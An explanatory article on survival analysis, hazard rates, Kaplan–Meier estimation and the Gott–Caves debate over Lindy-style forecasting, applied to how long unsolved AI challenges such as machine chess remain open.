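# Survival analysis and Lindy-style reasoning about unsolved AI challenges

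## Lifetimes, hazard rates and what counts as an open challenge

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on how long a problem has gone unsolved. Suppose researchers publish a task with a test for success, and 20 years later no machine has passed the test. One forecaster takes this as evidence that the task is hard and expects it to remain unsolved for decades more. Another looks at how far the field has come in that time and expects a solution soon. Who has the better case depends on how the chance of a solution changes as a problem gets older.

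Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Its textbook events are deaths and equipment failures, but the methods apply to any wait whose start and end can be dated. *Survival Models*, a chapter of Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, mentions age at marriage and time spent in a job. For an AI problem, the event is its solution.

A *challenge* is a publicly stated task that no machine had done when it was stated (or, for a mathematical conjecture, that nobody had proved), with a date of statement and a test for success. An open challenge's *age* is the time since it was stated, and its *remaining lifetime* is the time from now until someone solves it. Open challenges are *censored*, meaning the data end before anyone solves them, so a challenge's age is only a lower bound on its total lifetime.

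### The hazard rate and the survival curve

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a challenge is still open at age t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The *hazard rate* at age t is the chance per unit of time that someone solves the challenge at that age, given that it is still open. Because the hazard rate is measured only among open challenges, it can stay constant while the number of solutions per year drops. If researchers solve 10 of 100 challenges in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, they have solved a tenth of the open challenges each year, so the hazard rate has not changed.

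Either function determines the other. Rodríguez writes the hazard as f(t)/S(t), the density of solutions at age t divided by the share still open. Since f(t) is the speed at which S(t) falls, the hazard equals the downward slope of log S(t). Adding up the hazard over all ages from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard, and because S(0) = 1,

S(t) = exp(−cumulative hazard up to t).

A challenge with a hazard of 0.1 a year for five years and 0.3 a year for the next five has a cumulative hazard of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 at age ten. The probability that it is still open at that age is exp(−2.0), or 0.135.

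The median remaining lifetime can also be read off the survival curve. It is the horizontal distance from the present age to the point where the curve has fallen to half its present height (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). How this distance changes with age depends entirely on how the hazard rate changes.

In the exponential model, the hazard λ is constant, the survival function is exp(−λt) and the mean lifetime is 1/λ. A challenge that has been open for 20 years stays open for another ten with probability exp(−30λ)/exp(−20λ) = exp(−10λ), the same as for a new challenge. Ord's example is a radioactive particle, which is no closer to decay however long it has lasted. If challenges behaved like that, both forecasters would be wrong to infer anything from the 20 years.

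If the hazard rate falls with age, the survival curve takes longer to halve each time, so old challenges have a longer expected time left before they are solved than new ones. This is the broad form of the Lindy effect. Old challenges are likely to be solved sooner than new ones if the hazard rate rises with age.

Allen Downey's chapter *Better Than New* has an example of each of the three patterns in ordinary data. Incandescent bulbs wear out. In an Indian experiment with 50 of them, a new bulb lasted 1,414 hours on average, while one that had already burned for 1,000 hours lasted another 495 on average. Late pregnancy is close to the constant case. The average wait is 0.68 weeks at the start of week 39 and still 0.59 weeks at the start of week 41. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the average survival time is about 14 months at diagnosis, but patients who survive those 14 months live another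 18 on average, and those who reach five years live almost three more years on average. Identifying each pattern required records of many completed cases.

The Weibull model describes all three patterns with one formula. According to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*, the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced it in a 1951 paper, and engineers value it because it covers early failures, random failures and wear. In the notation of Rocke's *Parametric Survival Models* (2021), S(t) = exp(−(λt)^p), and the hazard is λp(λt)^(p−1). The hazard falls with age if the shape parameter p is below 1, rises if p is above 1, and is constant at p = 1, where the formula reduces to the exponential model. The comparison below shows how p affects three kinds of challenge that all have a median lifetime of ten years when new.

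| Age of the open challenge | Median remaining lifetime, p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 30 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| 20 years | 38 years | 10 years | 2.4 years |
| 40 years | 50 years | 10 years | 1.2 years |

The typical new challenge lasts equally long in all three columns, but the forecasts at age 20 differ by a factor of 16. An average lifetime is therefore little help in predicting how much longer an old challenge will last, and the shape of the hazard has to come from other information.

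### Six challenges by hand

Challenges that are still open make it harder to estimate lifetimes or hazard rates from a record of past challenges. In an invented record of six, for example, researchers solved three after 2, 5 and 9 years, and the other three are still open after 6, 15 and 30 years.

The average time to solution among the solved challenges, (2 + 5 + 9)/3 = 5.3 years, underestimates how long challenges last, because those that take less time to solve are more likely to be solved before the data end. Every open challenge has already lasted longer than 5.3 years.

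*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) gives the standard remedy, which assumes no particular shape for the hazard. The method divides survival into short steps and counts each case in every step through which it was observed. At age 2, one of the six open challenges is solved, so the estimated survival function drops to 5/6, or 0.83. At age 5, one of the remaining five is solved, and the estimate becomes 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67. At age 6, one challenge leaves the count still unsolved because its record stops there. At age 9, one of the remaining three is solved, and the estimate becomes 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44. The median lifetime is the age at which the curve first reaches 0.5 or less, here 9 years.

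The curve is flat at 0.44 from age 9 to age 30, where it stops. Kaplan and Meier state that when the longest observation is a case still open, the true value beyond it could lie anywhere between zero and the last estimate. The curve would also flatten if some challenges were impossible. Rodríguez covers this situation in discussing events that may never occur, such as marriage. For these events, S(t) levels off above zero and the mean waiting time does not exist, though there can still be an age by which half have married.

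Another approach is to assume a constant hazard λ and estimate only that number. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, shows how to include open cases in the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model. A challenge solved at age t contributes S(t) times the hazard, and one still open at age t contributes S(t) alone. For the six challenges the product is λ³ × exp(−67λ), where 67 is the total number of years under observation, 2 + 5 + 9 + 6 + 15 + 30. This is largest when λ is 3/67, or about 0.045 solutions per challenge-year, so the estimated mean lifetime is 67/3, or about 22 years.

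The same six challenges have yielded estimates of 5.3, 9 and 22 years. Most of that spread comes from leaving out the open cases. Applied to the solved challenges alone, the constant-hazard formula gives a rate of 3/16 a year, which is again a mean of 5.3 years. Including the 51 years that the open challenges have accumulated raises the mean to 22. The 9-year figure is lower partly because it is a median. Under a constant hazard the median is only 0.69 of the mean, which brings 22 down to 15.5. The remaining gap comes from assuming a constant hazard, whereas the Kaplan–Meier curve follows the early cluster of solutions.

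Kaplan and Meier mention a fairer comparison, due to Irwin, that averages lifetimes after capping each at a fixed limit. With a cap of 30 years, the Kaplan–Meier curve and the constant hazard both give a mean of 16.5 years. The exact match is luck, but the two methods that use the open cases do give similar results, while the one that ignores them is off by a factor of three.

The distortion can be much larger. In Kaplan and Meier's own example, 100 items start a test one year and 1,000 more start the next, and 250 of the second batch are still working when the test ends. Dropping those 250 puts two-year survival at 0.018, which they call "an absurd result"; the proper estimate is 0.127. Assuming that open cases stay open also distorts the estimate. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, a history of the method, notes that treating patients as alive until the end of a study,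 even though nobody observed them that long, makes the estimate too high. In the six-challenge record, that assumption would put the share still open after age 9 at 0.5, compared with the 0.44 above.

Six cases give only a rough estimate of the rate. Rodríguez's large-sample formula gives a standard error of √3/67, or 0.026, against an estimate of 0.045. One standard error either way puts the mean lifetime between 14 and 53 years. The relative error depends on the number of solutions, not the number of challenges, so a long list with very few solutions is nearly as uninformative as a short one.

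The data are even weaker evidence about the shape of the hazard, which is what the two forecasters disagree about. All three solutions came in a challenge's first nine years, and the two challenges that have passed that age have since gone a combined 27 years without a solution. This suggests a falling hazard, but a constant hazard of 0.045 a year would also produce 27 years without a solution about 30% of the time. By Ord's halving recipe, the challenge now aged 6 has a median remaining lifetime of more than 24 years on the Kaplan–Meier curve and 15.5 years on the exponential model, and six cases are too few to give a good reason to prefer either.

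Both estimates also assume that the end of observation is unrelated to a challenge's prospects. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives a medical counterexample in which patients withdraw from a trial because their condition is getting worse. Similarly, organisers might retire an AI test because machines have nearly passed it. Recording that test only as "open at age 4" would make challenges look more durable than they are.

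The other assumption is that survival depends on age, not on the calendar year. Kaplan and Meier worry about a change in surgical technique partway through a study, which helps only the later patients. A better machine-learning method would become available for every open challenge in the same year, whether the challenge was 2 or 30 years old, and a curve drawn by age would spread the resulting jump in solutions across the whole range of ages. Kaplan and Meier suggest grouping cases by starting date and comparing the groups, which needs far more than six cases.

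### Start date, test and list

Every estimate of how long challenges last depends on three choices: the start date, the test for success and the list of challenges. Kaplan and Meier assume that the starting event is observed, but a challenge often has several possible starting events. If the 30-year-old challenge got a precise public statement only 12 years ago, the constant-hazard mean drops from 22 years to 16. Clark and colleagues advise choosing an end-point that nobody can misclassify, which is why cancer researchers trust death from any cause over death from a particular one. People dispute solutions to AI challenges much as doctors dispute causes of death. Suppose a stricter judge rejects the solution that came after 2 years, and that challenge is still open at age 12. The mean then rises from 22 years to 38. The list matters as much. A compiler who forgets the 30-year-old challenge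 gets a mean of 12 years.

The list is probably the hardest of the three to get right, because it depends on which problems people remember. Bergal collected conjectures from Wikipedia for *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, and warned that people may remember an old conjecture more readily if someone has solved it, which would make lifetimes look too short. Especially hard problems may also be more notable, which would make lifetimes look too long, and the two errors may not cancel.

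We can partly correct for challenges that join a list late. Kaplan and Meier count an item only from the age at which observation began, since nobody would have listed it if it had been solved before then. If a compiler added the 30-year-old challenge at age 20, only its last ten years belong in the total, and the constant-hazard mean is 16 years instead of 22.

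## Gott's argument from age alone, and its critics

All the survival curves and hazard rates above come from records of other challenges, and a new kind of task may have no such record. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, proposed a forecast that needs only a thing's age in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). The Copernican principle is the working assumption in astronomy that observers on Earth are not in a special place. Gott extended it to time, assuming that people do not observe a thing at a special moment in its history. He calls the resulting calculation the *delta-t argument*.

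### From a random moment to a forecast

Suppose a challenge will stay open for T years in all, and someone asks about it when its age is t. If nothing is special about the moment of asking, the fraction t/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 50% chance that it falls between 1/4 and 3/4. At 1/4, three quarters of the lifetime are still to come, and the remaining lifetime is three times the age. At 3/4, only a quarter is left, which is a third of the age. With 50% probability, then,

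t/3 < remaining lifetime < 3t.

The 95% version leaves out the first and last fortieth of the lifetime. If t/T is 1/40, the remaining lifetime is 39 times the age, and if t/T is 39/40, it is 1/39 of the age. With 95% probability,

t/39 < remaining lifetime < 39t.

By the same reasoning, the chance that the remaining lifetime is at least Y times the age is 1/(1 + Y). A challenge that has been open for 20 years has a 50% chance of lasting another 20, a 20% chance of lasting another 80, and about a 5% chance of being solved within a year. The median remaining lifetime equals the age, which is the narrow form of the Lindy effect. Gott derives it without any data on lifetimes.

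Gott had the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In an account that the physicist Carlton Caves quotes in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Gott recalls telling a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting at least 2⅔ more years but no more than 24. It came down 20 years later. For the *Nature* paper he switched to 95% intervals and applied them to the human species. He took the species to be 200,000 years old and predicted that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

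### Plays and world leaders

On 27 May 1993, the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Gott phoned the theatres showing the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway productions listed in *The New Yorker* to find out how long each had been running. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that 40 had closed by then, all within their 95% limits. *Marisol* was 7 days old and ran for 10 more. *Cats* was 3,885 days old and ran for another 2,663. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the limits. Gott also listed the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. His limits were right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided. That count assumes that no leader stays in office past the age of 100.

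These are good results, but the intervals are very wide, with the upper limit always 1,521 times the lower one. For *Cats*, the interval was 100 days to 415 years. *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) reports Caves's complaint to Physics World that "anyone could have written down such a long time-scale" and had the same success.

A hit rate near 95% is also weak evidence for the forecasts. They fail only for things in the first or last fortieth of their lifetimes, and on an ordinary date that is about one in 20 of the things in progress, however long they last. Using actuarial tables, Gott calculated that his 95% limits would be right for 96% of everyone alive in May 1993. He was 46.3 years old at the time, and the limits gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years, a range too wide to be of use to him.

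Better evidence about leaders comes from a study by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which Gott cites. They examined 2,256 leaders and found that, of the variables they tried, time already spent in power best predicted how much longer a leader would last. That supports forecasting from age in politics, but they learned it from data on past leaders, and a similar study of dogs or light bulbs would have come out differently.

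Gott accepts that information beyond age can sharpen a forecast. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the delta-t argument gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the terms of earlier presidents instead, Gott got a range of 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the historical rates of death, resignation and defeat narrowed this to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. All three forecasts were right, but the ratio between the upper and lower limits fell from about 1,500 to 60 and then to 12. In Gott's view, the argument from age is for cases where nobody has this other information.

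### The prior behind the forecast

In a 1994 letter to *Nature*, P. Buch pointed out that a forecaster cannot get a probability for an unknown lifetime without a *prior*, a probability distribution over lifetimes held before seeing the evidence. He showed which prior reproduces Gott's numbers, and Gott adopted the calculation as a second justification.

The prior density for the total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T. It gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, so a lifetime between 1 and 10 years is as probable as one between 10 and 100. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys, and recommend it for a positive quantity of unknown scale. If the moment of asking is random, a challenge that lasts T years is equally likely to be at any age up to T. The probability of finding it at age t is therefore proportional to 1/T if T is at least t, and zero otherwise. Multiplying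 the prior by this probability gives a density proportional to 1/T² for lifetimes longer than t. Scaled to add up to 1, the density is t/T², so the chance that the total lifetime is at least N years is t/N. For N = (1 + Y)t this is 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's result.

Jeffreys had solved the same problem for trams. A traveller in an unfamiliar town, where the trams are numbered upwards from 1, sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to know how many trams the town has. Jeffreys calculated a 50% chance that it has 200 or more and a 10% chance that it has 1,000 or more.

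Buch thought the prior unreasonable because its total probability is infinite. Gott replied that the distribution is proper after the observation, which is enough for a forecast. Caves agrees with Gott on this point.

### Caves and the old dogs

Caves objects instead that Buch's calculation leaves out a factor of T, which cancels the 1/T. Suppose researchers state challenges at a steady rate, and half of them last 10 years and half last 100. A forecaster comes across one aged 5. An age of 5 is ten times as probable for a 10-year challenge as for a 100-year one, because the 100-year challenge has ten times as many possible ages. Gott's reasoning therefore makes the shorter lifetime ten times as likely. But at any moment ten times as many 100-year challenges are open, so the forecaster is ten times as likely to come across one. The two factors cancel and the odds stay even. Learning the age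 only rules out lifetimes shorter than 5 years.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives the general form. Once a forecaster knows that the age is t, the chance of a remaining lifetime of at least Y times t is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), where S is the survival function. This result doesn't require the Copernican principle. Caves agrees that someone who finds a thing in progress, with no idea when it began, has a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its lifetime. But that person can't convert this into a forecast in years without learning the age, and once they learn it, the forecast depends on their prior over lifetimes.

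Caves's ratio equals 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if the prior is proportional to 1/T², not 1/T. *How to Select Observers* (2020) makes the same correction. In survival analysis, this means the hazard rate is 1/t at age t, so a 20-year-old challenge would have a 5% chance per year of being solved and a 40-year-old one 2.5%. Observing a challenge at a random moment does not justify this specific claim about how hard old challenges are to solve.

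Caves gives examples where the claim is plainly false. A captive knows that a timer releases poison gas after 30 minutes and wakes to find it at 20. Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more minutes, but the captive has exactly 10. Under the same rule, a visitor at a woman's fiftieth birthday party would have to give her an even chance of living past 100. Another example is an atom with a known decay rate. It follows the exponential model, and Gott has said that his rule does not apply there.

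In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of doing so, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 and had only an 11% chance of losing money overall. "I don't do bets," Gott told Physics World. In 2008 Caves checked with the owners and found that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 age, so Gott would have lost $6,000.

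Gott replied that the bet was biased because the rule holds for a dog picked at random from the 24, and the oldest and youngest in a sample are special by definition. When he checked the full list a few months after Caves had compiled it, all the dogs had outlived their lower limits, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any prospect of outliving their upper ones. He therefore expected at least 22 of his 24 intervals to be right.

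Gott and Caves are both correct about the dogs. But Gott's published forecasts, such as those for the Berlin Wall and the journal *Nature*, concern single things whose age he knew, and Caves objects to that use of the argument. A forecaster who picks a mathematical conjecture because it has been famous for a century is also choosing from the old end of the sample. Whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low depends on the hazard rate at that age.

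A baseball example is closer to an open challenge because it involves waiting for a success. In 1996 Gott considered the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917, and gave a 95% chance that their next win would come between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and he counts the forecast as a success. Caves points out that under Gott's rule the chance of a win by 2005 was only 10%. If each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, it would be 26%. That assumption is crude, but it uses some knowledge of baseball.

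### Forecasting with no known time scale

Gott replies that the cancellation argument works only for a forecaster who knows the typical lifetime. In the tram problem, the extra factor applies to a man in his home town, because people are more likely to come from large towns. Gott grants that if the man knows the average size of towns, the factor cancels and tram number 100 is evidence only that there are at least 100 trams. If the man does not know the average, Gott gives it a Jeffreys prior. Integrating over the possible averages, with the extra weight for large towns included, gives a prior proportional to 1/n for the number of trams n in the home town. The observation multiplies this by another 1/n, which gives Gott's rule.

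Caves concedes something close to this. Weighting by T turns a prior of 1/T² for all lifetimes into one of 1/T for things in progress, so the two priors express the same state of ignorance. Caves even recommends Gott's rule when a forecaster can identify no time scale, but he thinks this almost never happens with human institutions, where generations, careers and budgets set obvious scales.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland side with Gott on the main point. They imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A clock beside one geyser shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a clock beside another shows 10 years. The visitor would be amazed if the second geyser stopped just then, but not surprised if the first did. They conclude that the visitor should expect the second to last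 longer, and that it is hard to keep rejecting this conclusion in practice.

Monton and Kierland have three answers to the cancellation argument, which the physicist Ken Olum had also made. A forecaster's prior can describe the things in progress now, in which case it already includes the extra factor. Things may also begin at an uneven rate, so the factor need not be exactly T. And people may be more likely to encounter a thing at some stages of its life than at others. Any of these breaks the exact cancellation, and the age then carries some information. The second and third answers show only that Caves's result has assumptions of its own, not that older things will last longer. Monton and Kierland themselves describe cases in which greater age should shorten the forecast.

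Monton and Kierland also concede a good deal to Caves. Someone who stumbles on a couple one minute after their wedding should not give the marriage a 50% chance of ending within the next minute, because everyone knows roughly how long marriages last. People have some knowledge of this kind about most things, and in those cases Monton and Kierland advise starting from a prior that includes it and updating in the ordinary way. In many circumstances, this still leaves a tendency to expect the older thing to have more time left.

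The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that a person without data should get some. Monton and Kierland respond that this does not help when data cannot be obtained, and that a forecaster may use Gott's rule in the meantime. Their response has some force for the future of the human species, which was Gott's subject, but less for AI challenges, because mathematicians and AI researchers have left dated records of solved and unsolved conjectures and benchmarks.

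Monton had earlier criticized Gott. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), he and Roush raised four objections: that the predictions are weaker than they look, that Gott has no right to assume that the human race will not last forever, that some versions of the argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument refutes itself. In 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought Gott "mostly right" where there is no other information. His paper with Kierland shows that the version with a Jeffreys prior is consistent with Bayesian updating. A forecaster who applies it 10 minutes into the geyser's eruption, then updates on the geyser still erupting at 20 minutes, gets the same probabilities as one who first applies it at 20 minutes.

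The objection that something might last forever matters more for challenges than for plays. Gott argues against the *Cats* slogan "Now and Forever" on the grounds that if the show ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would see it at an immense age, so an audience in its eleventh year would be in a very special position. The same reasoning would let a forecaster conclude that any task open for 11 years is possible, which cannot be right, because some tasks may be impossible for any machine, however long they have been open. Gott's rule gives the chance that a challenge will last 39 times its age only if we assume that it will eventually be solved.

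### Why the estimate is right on average

The simplest forecast from Gott's argument is that the remaining lifetime will equal the current age. Ord proves that this estimate is too high exactly as often as it is too low, whatever the lifetimes are. He draws each lifetime as a horizontal bar and supposes that someone makes the estimate once in every year of it. The estimate is too low in the first half of the bar, when more time remains than has passed, and too high in the second half. Each bar therefore splits evenly, and so does any collection of bars, including one where the hazard rate rises steeply with age, as it does for adult humans.

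The proof uses no information about lifetimes, so it puts no limit on the size of the errors. Suppose every challenge lasted exactly 80 years. A forecaster using Gott's estimate would underestimate the remaining lifetime by 78 years at age 1 and overestimate it by 78 years at age 79, with an average error of 40 years. A forecaster who knew that every challenge lasted 80 years would never be wrong. Ord compares Gott's estimate with the median remaining lifetime read off the survival curve, which is also too high half the time but has the smallest average error of any estimate. The two estimates are equal only if survival falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does for the Pareto lifetimes that Caves's corrected prior describes.

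The balance also holds only across all ages taken together. In the 80-year example, every estimate made before age 40 is too low and every estimate made after it is too high, so a forecaster who knows the challenge's age does not face even odds.

### Machine chess, 1950 to 1997

Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess in March 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997. Shannon did not set beating the champion as his test, but if we count his paper as the start of the problem and the match as its solution, the problem had a lifetime of 47 years. The table shows what a forecaster using Gott's argument would have predicted in three different years.

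| Year of forecast | Age | Estimated remaining lifetime | Actual remaining lifetime | 50% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10 years | 10 years (solved in 1970) | 37 years | 3.3 to 30 years | 3 months to 390 years |
| 1973 | 23 years | 23 years (solved in 1996) | 24 years | 7.7 to 69 years | 7 months to 897 years |
| 1990 | 40 years | 40 years (solved in 2030) | 7 years | 13 to 120 years | 1 year to 1,560 years |

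The 1973 estimate is off by only one year because 1973 happens to be the middle of the lifetime. Earlier estimates are all too low and later ones too high, with an average error of half the lifetime, or about 23.5 years. The 50% interval contains the true answer only from about 1962 to 1985, so it misses in both 1960 and 1990.

The 95% interval is right in all three years. It fails only in roughly the first and last 14 months of the challenge's lifetime, until the spring of 1951 and from about March 1996. Those 28 months are necessarily 5% of the lifetime. The share would be the same for a challenge that lasted 4 years or 400, so the chess record is not evidence for Gott's argument.

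In 1990 the rule gave a 15% chance that a machine would beat the champion within seven years. A forecaster who followed the field would have had better information, because Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Caves argues that, in forecasting generally, news of how a thing is progressing is usually more useful than any prior about how long such things last.

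### The moment of asking

Most people who asked whether a machine could beat the world chess champion were asking in the last 14 months before one did. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match in February 1996, after losing the opening game, and a rematch followed in May 1997. Gott's rule, applied between the two matches to a challenge that was then 46 years old, gave a machine about a 3% chance of winning the second.

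Gott recognises that the moment of observation has to be random. He would not use his formula at a wedding, because guests are there to witness the beginning of the marriage. Monton and Kierland give the example of a bus tour that takes visitors to see a geyser start erupting. After a few minutes the visitors know how long the eruption has lasted, but they would have seen it at that age whether it was going to last an hour or years, so its age is no evidence of how long it will continue. They add that the moment can be special in other ways without invalidating the forecast. If a ranger calls visitors over because a geyser is about to turn purple, and nobody knows whether that happens early or late in an eruption, the formula still applies.

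People have similar reasons to ask about AI challenges at particular times. A new benchmark comes with a paper and press coverage, and readers want to know how long it will last. Gott's rule would give a month-old benchmark a 50% chance of being solved within a month. Interest then fades until a system gets close, when forecasters return to a challenge that may be several years old with only months left. People therefore ask early or late in a challenge's life, whereas nobody knows when the geyser's purple phase comes.

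Suppose half of all forecasts come at random moments and the other half come in the first or last tenth of a challenge's lifetime. Gott's 95% interval would then be wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%, and his 50% interval would be right only 25% of the time. If the clustered forecasts come mostly near the end, the estimate that the remaining lifetime equals the age will also be too high more often than too low.

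One way around this is to choose a date in advance and take every challenge open on that date, as Gott did with plays and leaders. That removes the influence of publicity, but it works only if challenges have been appearing at a steady rate. If every challenge lasted ten years and the number of new ones doubled every five, two thirds of those open on any date would be less than five years old, and the estimate would be too low for them.

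## The Lindy effect and how it arises

Gott's simplest forecast, that a thing will last as long again as it already has, is one version of the Lindy effect. Gott does not use the name, and Ord believes his 2023 paper was the first to work out the connection. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York restaurant where show-business people met at night to discuss one another's careers. Goldman (1964), in *Lindy's Law*, a short piece for The New Republic, reported their theory that a television comedian's life expectancy is "proportional to the total amount of his exposure". His examples imply the opposite, that the more exposure a comedian has had, the less career is left. A comedian who takes on a weekly programme will probably not outlast the first season, while one who appears only in occasional specials may go on into old age.

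The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reversed this in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), writing that a person's collected works, however long, will "on the average continue for an equal additional amount". Nassim Taleb took up the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). He expects a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40. If it lasts ten more years, he expects another 50 after that. (He also writes that each year of survival doubles the remaining life expectancy, which does not fit this example.) Taleb thought the effect applied to everything without a natural upper limit to its lifespan, and he took long survival as a sign of robustness.

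Ord doubts that Taleb's distinction between perishable and non-perishable things determines where the Lindy effect applies. Many insects, frogs and grasses are perishable, yet so many die young that the older ones can expect more remaining life than the newborn. The distinction is not much use for open challenges either. A conjecture does not wear out, but the people working on it learn, which could shorten its remaining lifetime.

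### The mean and the median

The broad claim is that remaining lifetime grows with age. Narrower versions specify by how much. In Mandelbrot's version, the mean remaining lifetime equals the current age, and in Gott's, the median does.

Eliazar (2017) showed in *Lindy's Law* that each claim holds at every age only if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which S(t) is proportional to 1/t^α. If the mean remaining lifetime is always p times the age, α is 1 + 1/p. If the median is always q times the age, α is ln 2 / ln(1 + q). Setting p and q to 1 gives an exponent of 2 for the mean and 1 for the median, so the two narrow claims cannot both be true of the same challenges.

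If the median remaining lifetime equals the current age, a challenge aged 10 has an even chance of reaching 20, and one aged 20 has an even chance of reaching 40. The probability of survival therefore halves whenever age doubles, as 1/t does. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives the expected total lifetime of a technology with a Pareto-distributed lifetime that has reached age k as αk/(α − 1). Subtracting k leaves a mean remaining lifetime of k/(α − 1), which equals k only if α is 2.

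The choice of exponent greatly affects the forecast. With an exponent of 2, a 20-year-old challenge has a mean remaining lifetime of 20 years, but the median is only 8.3 years because a few very long lifetimes raise the mean. The challenge has a 25% chance of lasting another 20 years. With an exponent of 1, that chance is 50%, the median is 20 years, and the mean is infinite.

Ord thinks an infinite mean does not rule the model out, since nobody observes a mean directly. But he worries that such a mean depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than any in the data, so a single unforeseen development that cut off the longest lifetimes would change it completely. The median is much less sensitive to this, so it is the safer quantity to forecast for a challenge.

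A Pareto distribution cannot describe a challenge's lifetime from the day someone states it, because the hazard rate, α/t, grows without limit as t approaches zero. This is why Cook's lifetimes start at 1 rather than 0. The narrow claims can therefore hold only above some minimum age.

### When researchers give up

A Lindy effect can arise when the hazard rate of each challenge falls over time. Taleb has this sort of process in mind when he describes things that grow stronger from the shocks they survive. A conjecture does not become harder because someone has failed to prove it, but fewer people may be trying, which would lower its hazard rate.

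Suppose 20 research groups take up a new challenge, and each has a 1% chance per year of solving it, independently of the others. The hazard rate is about 0.2 a year, and the median remaining lifetime is 3.5 years. If 18 groups have moved on to other work five years later, the hazard rate falls to 0.02 a year and the median remaining lifetime rises to 35 years. The hazard rate can also fall without anyone leaving, if researchers try the most promising methods first and are left with weaker ones.

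If lost effort fully explains the falling hazard, a forecaster who can count the groups doesn't need to know the challenge's age. The forecast could also change abruptly. A prize that brought all 18 groups back would return the hazard to 0.2 at any age.

### Easy challenges leave first

The average hazard rate of a set of challenges can fall even if the hazard rate of each challenge stays the same. This happens in a *mixed population*, a set of challenges with different hazard rates, because researchers tend to solve the easy ones first. Suppose half the challenges in a set have a hazard of 0.2 a year and the other half 0.02. The average hazard is 0.11 at the start. After 10 years, only 14% of the open challenges are easy ones, and the average hazard is 0.046. After 20 years, the easy share is 3% and the average is 0.025. For an open challenge picked at random, without knowing which kind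 it is, the median remaining lifetime is 9 years at the start, 27 years at age 10 and 33 years at age 20.

Once nearly all the open challenges are hard ones, the median remaining lifetime approaches its upper limit of 34.7 years. More generally, Ord shows that if every hazard rate is above some fixed minimum, the survival curve eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades. The effect continues indefinitely only if some hazard rates are arbitrarily close to zero.

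Frank Proschan found a mixed population in the air conditioners of Boeing 720 aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes his data from 17 planes. When he pooled the times between failures, a test sensitive to falling failure rates gave a p-value of 0.007 against a single constant rate for all planes. The air conditioners seemed to be getting more reliable with time. But when he tested each plane separately, he found no good reason to reject a constant rate, and he concluded that the rates differed from plane to plane. Each separate test had much less data than the pooled one, so it could have missed a small decline.

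Proschan could test the planes one at a time because each air conditioner failed repeatedly, but researchers solve a challenge only once. We cannot tell from solution dates alone whether the challenges are identical, with hazards that all fall over time, or mixed, with hazards that differ but stay constant, because both cases can produce exactly the same survival curve. As Ord points out, telling them apart requires either repeated trials on one object or a way to inspect each object and measure its hazard.

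Grouping cases can help show how much of a falling hazard comes from mixing. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) studies how long text lasts in the instruction files that software projects keep for an AI coding agent. After controlling for file size, it found that the risk of deletion fell by about 6% with each further revision of the file. To estimate the effect of mixing, it fitted the hazard twice for each project, allowing the underlying rate to vary the second time, and compared the slopes. This required at least five deletions per project. A similar study of AI challenges could group them by field, but many fields would have too few solutions.

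If challenges vary in difficulty, a challenge's age is indirect evidence of how hard it is. A forecaster who already knew that a challenge had a constant hazard of 0.02 would make the same forecast at age 1 as at age 20. The more accurate expert opinion about a challenge's difficulty is, the less its age would add to the forecast.

Taleb has also proposed a model in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it hits a lower limit and the thing's life ends. This gives a Pareto exponent of 1/2 and a median remaining lifetime of three times the age. The model fits AI challenges poorly because the abilities of machines have mostly increased.

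### A constant rate that nobody knows

A forecaster may have only one challenge and no similar ones to compare it with. The challenge's age is still informative if its hazard rate is constant but unknown, because someone would probably have solved it already if the rate were high.

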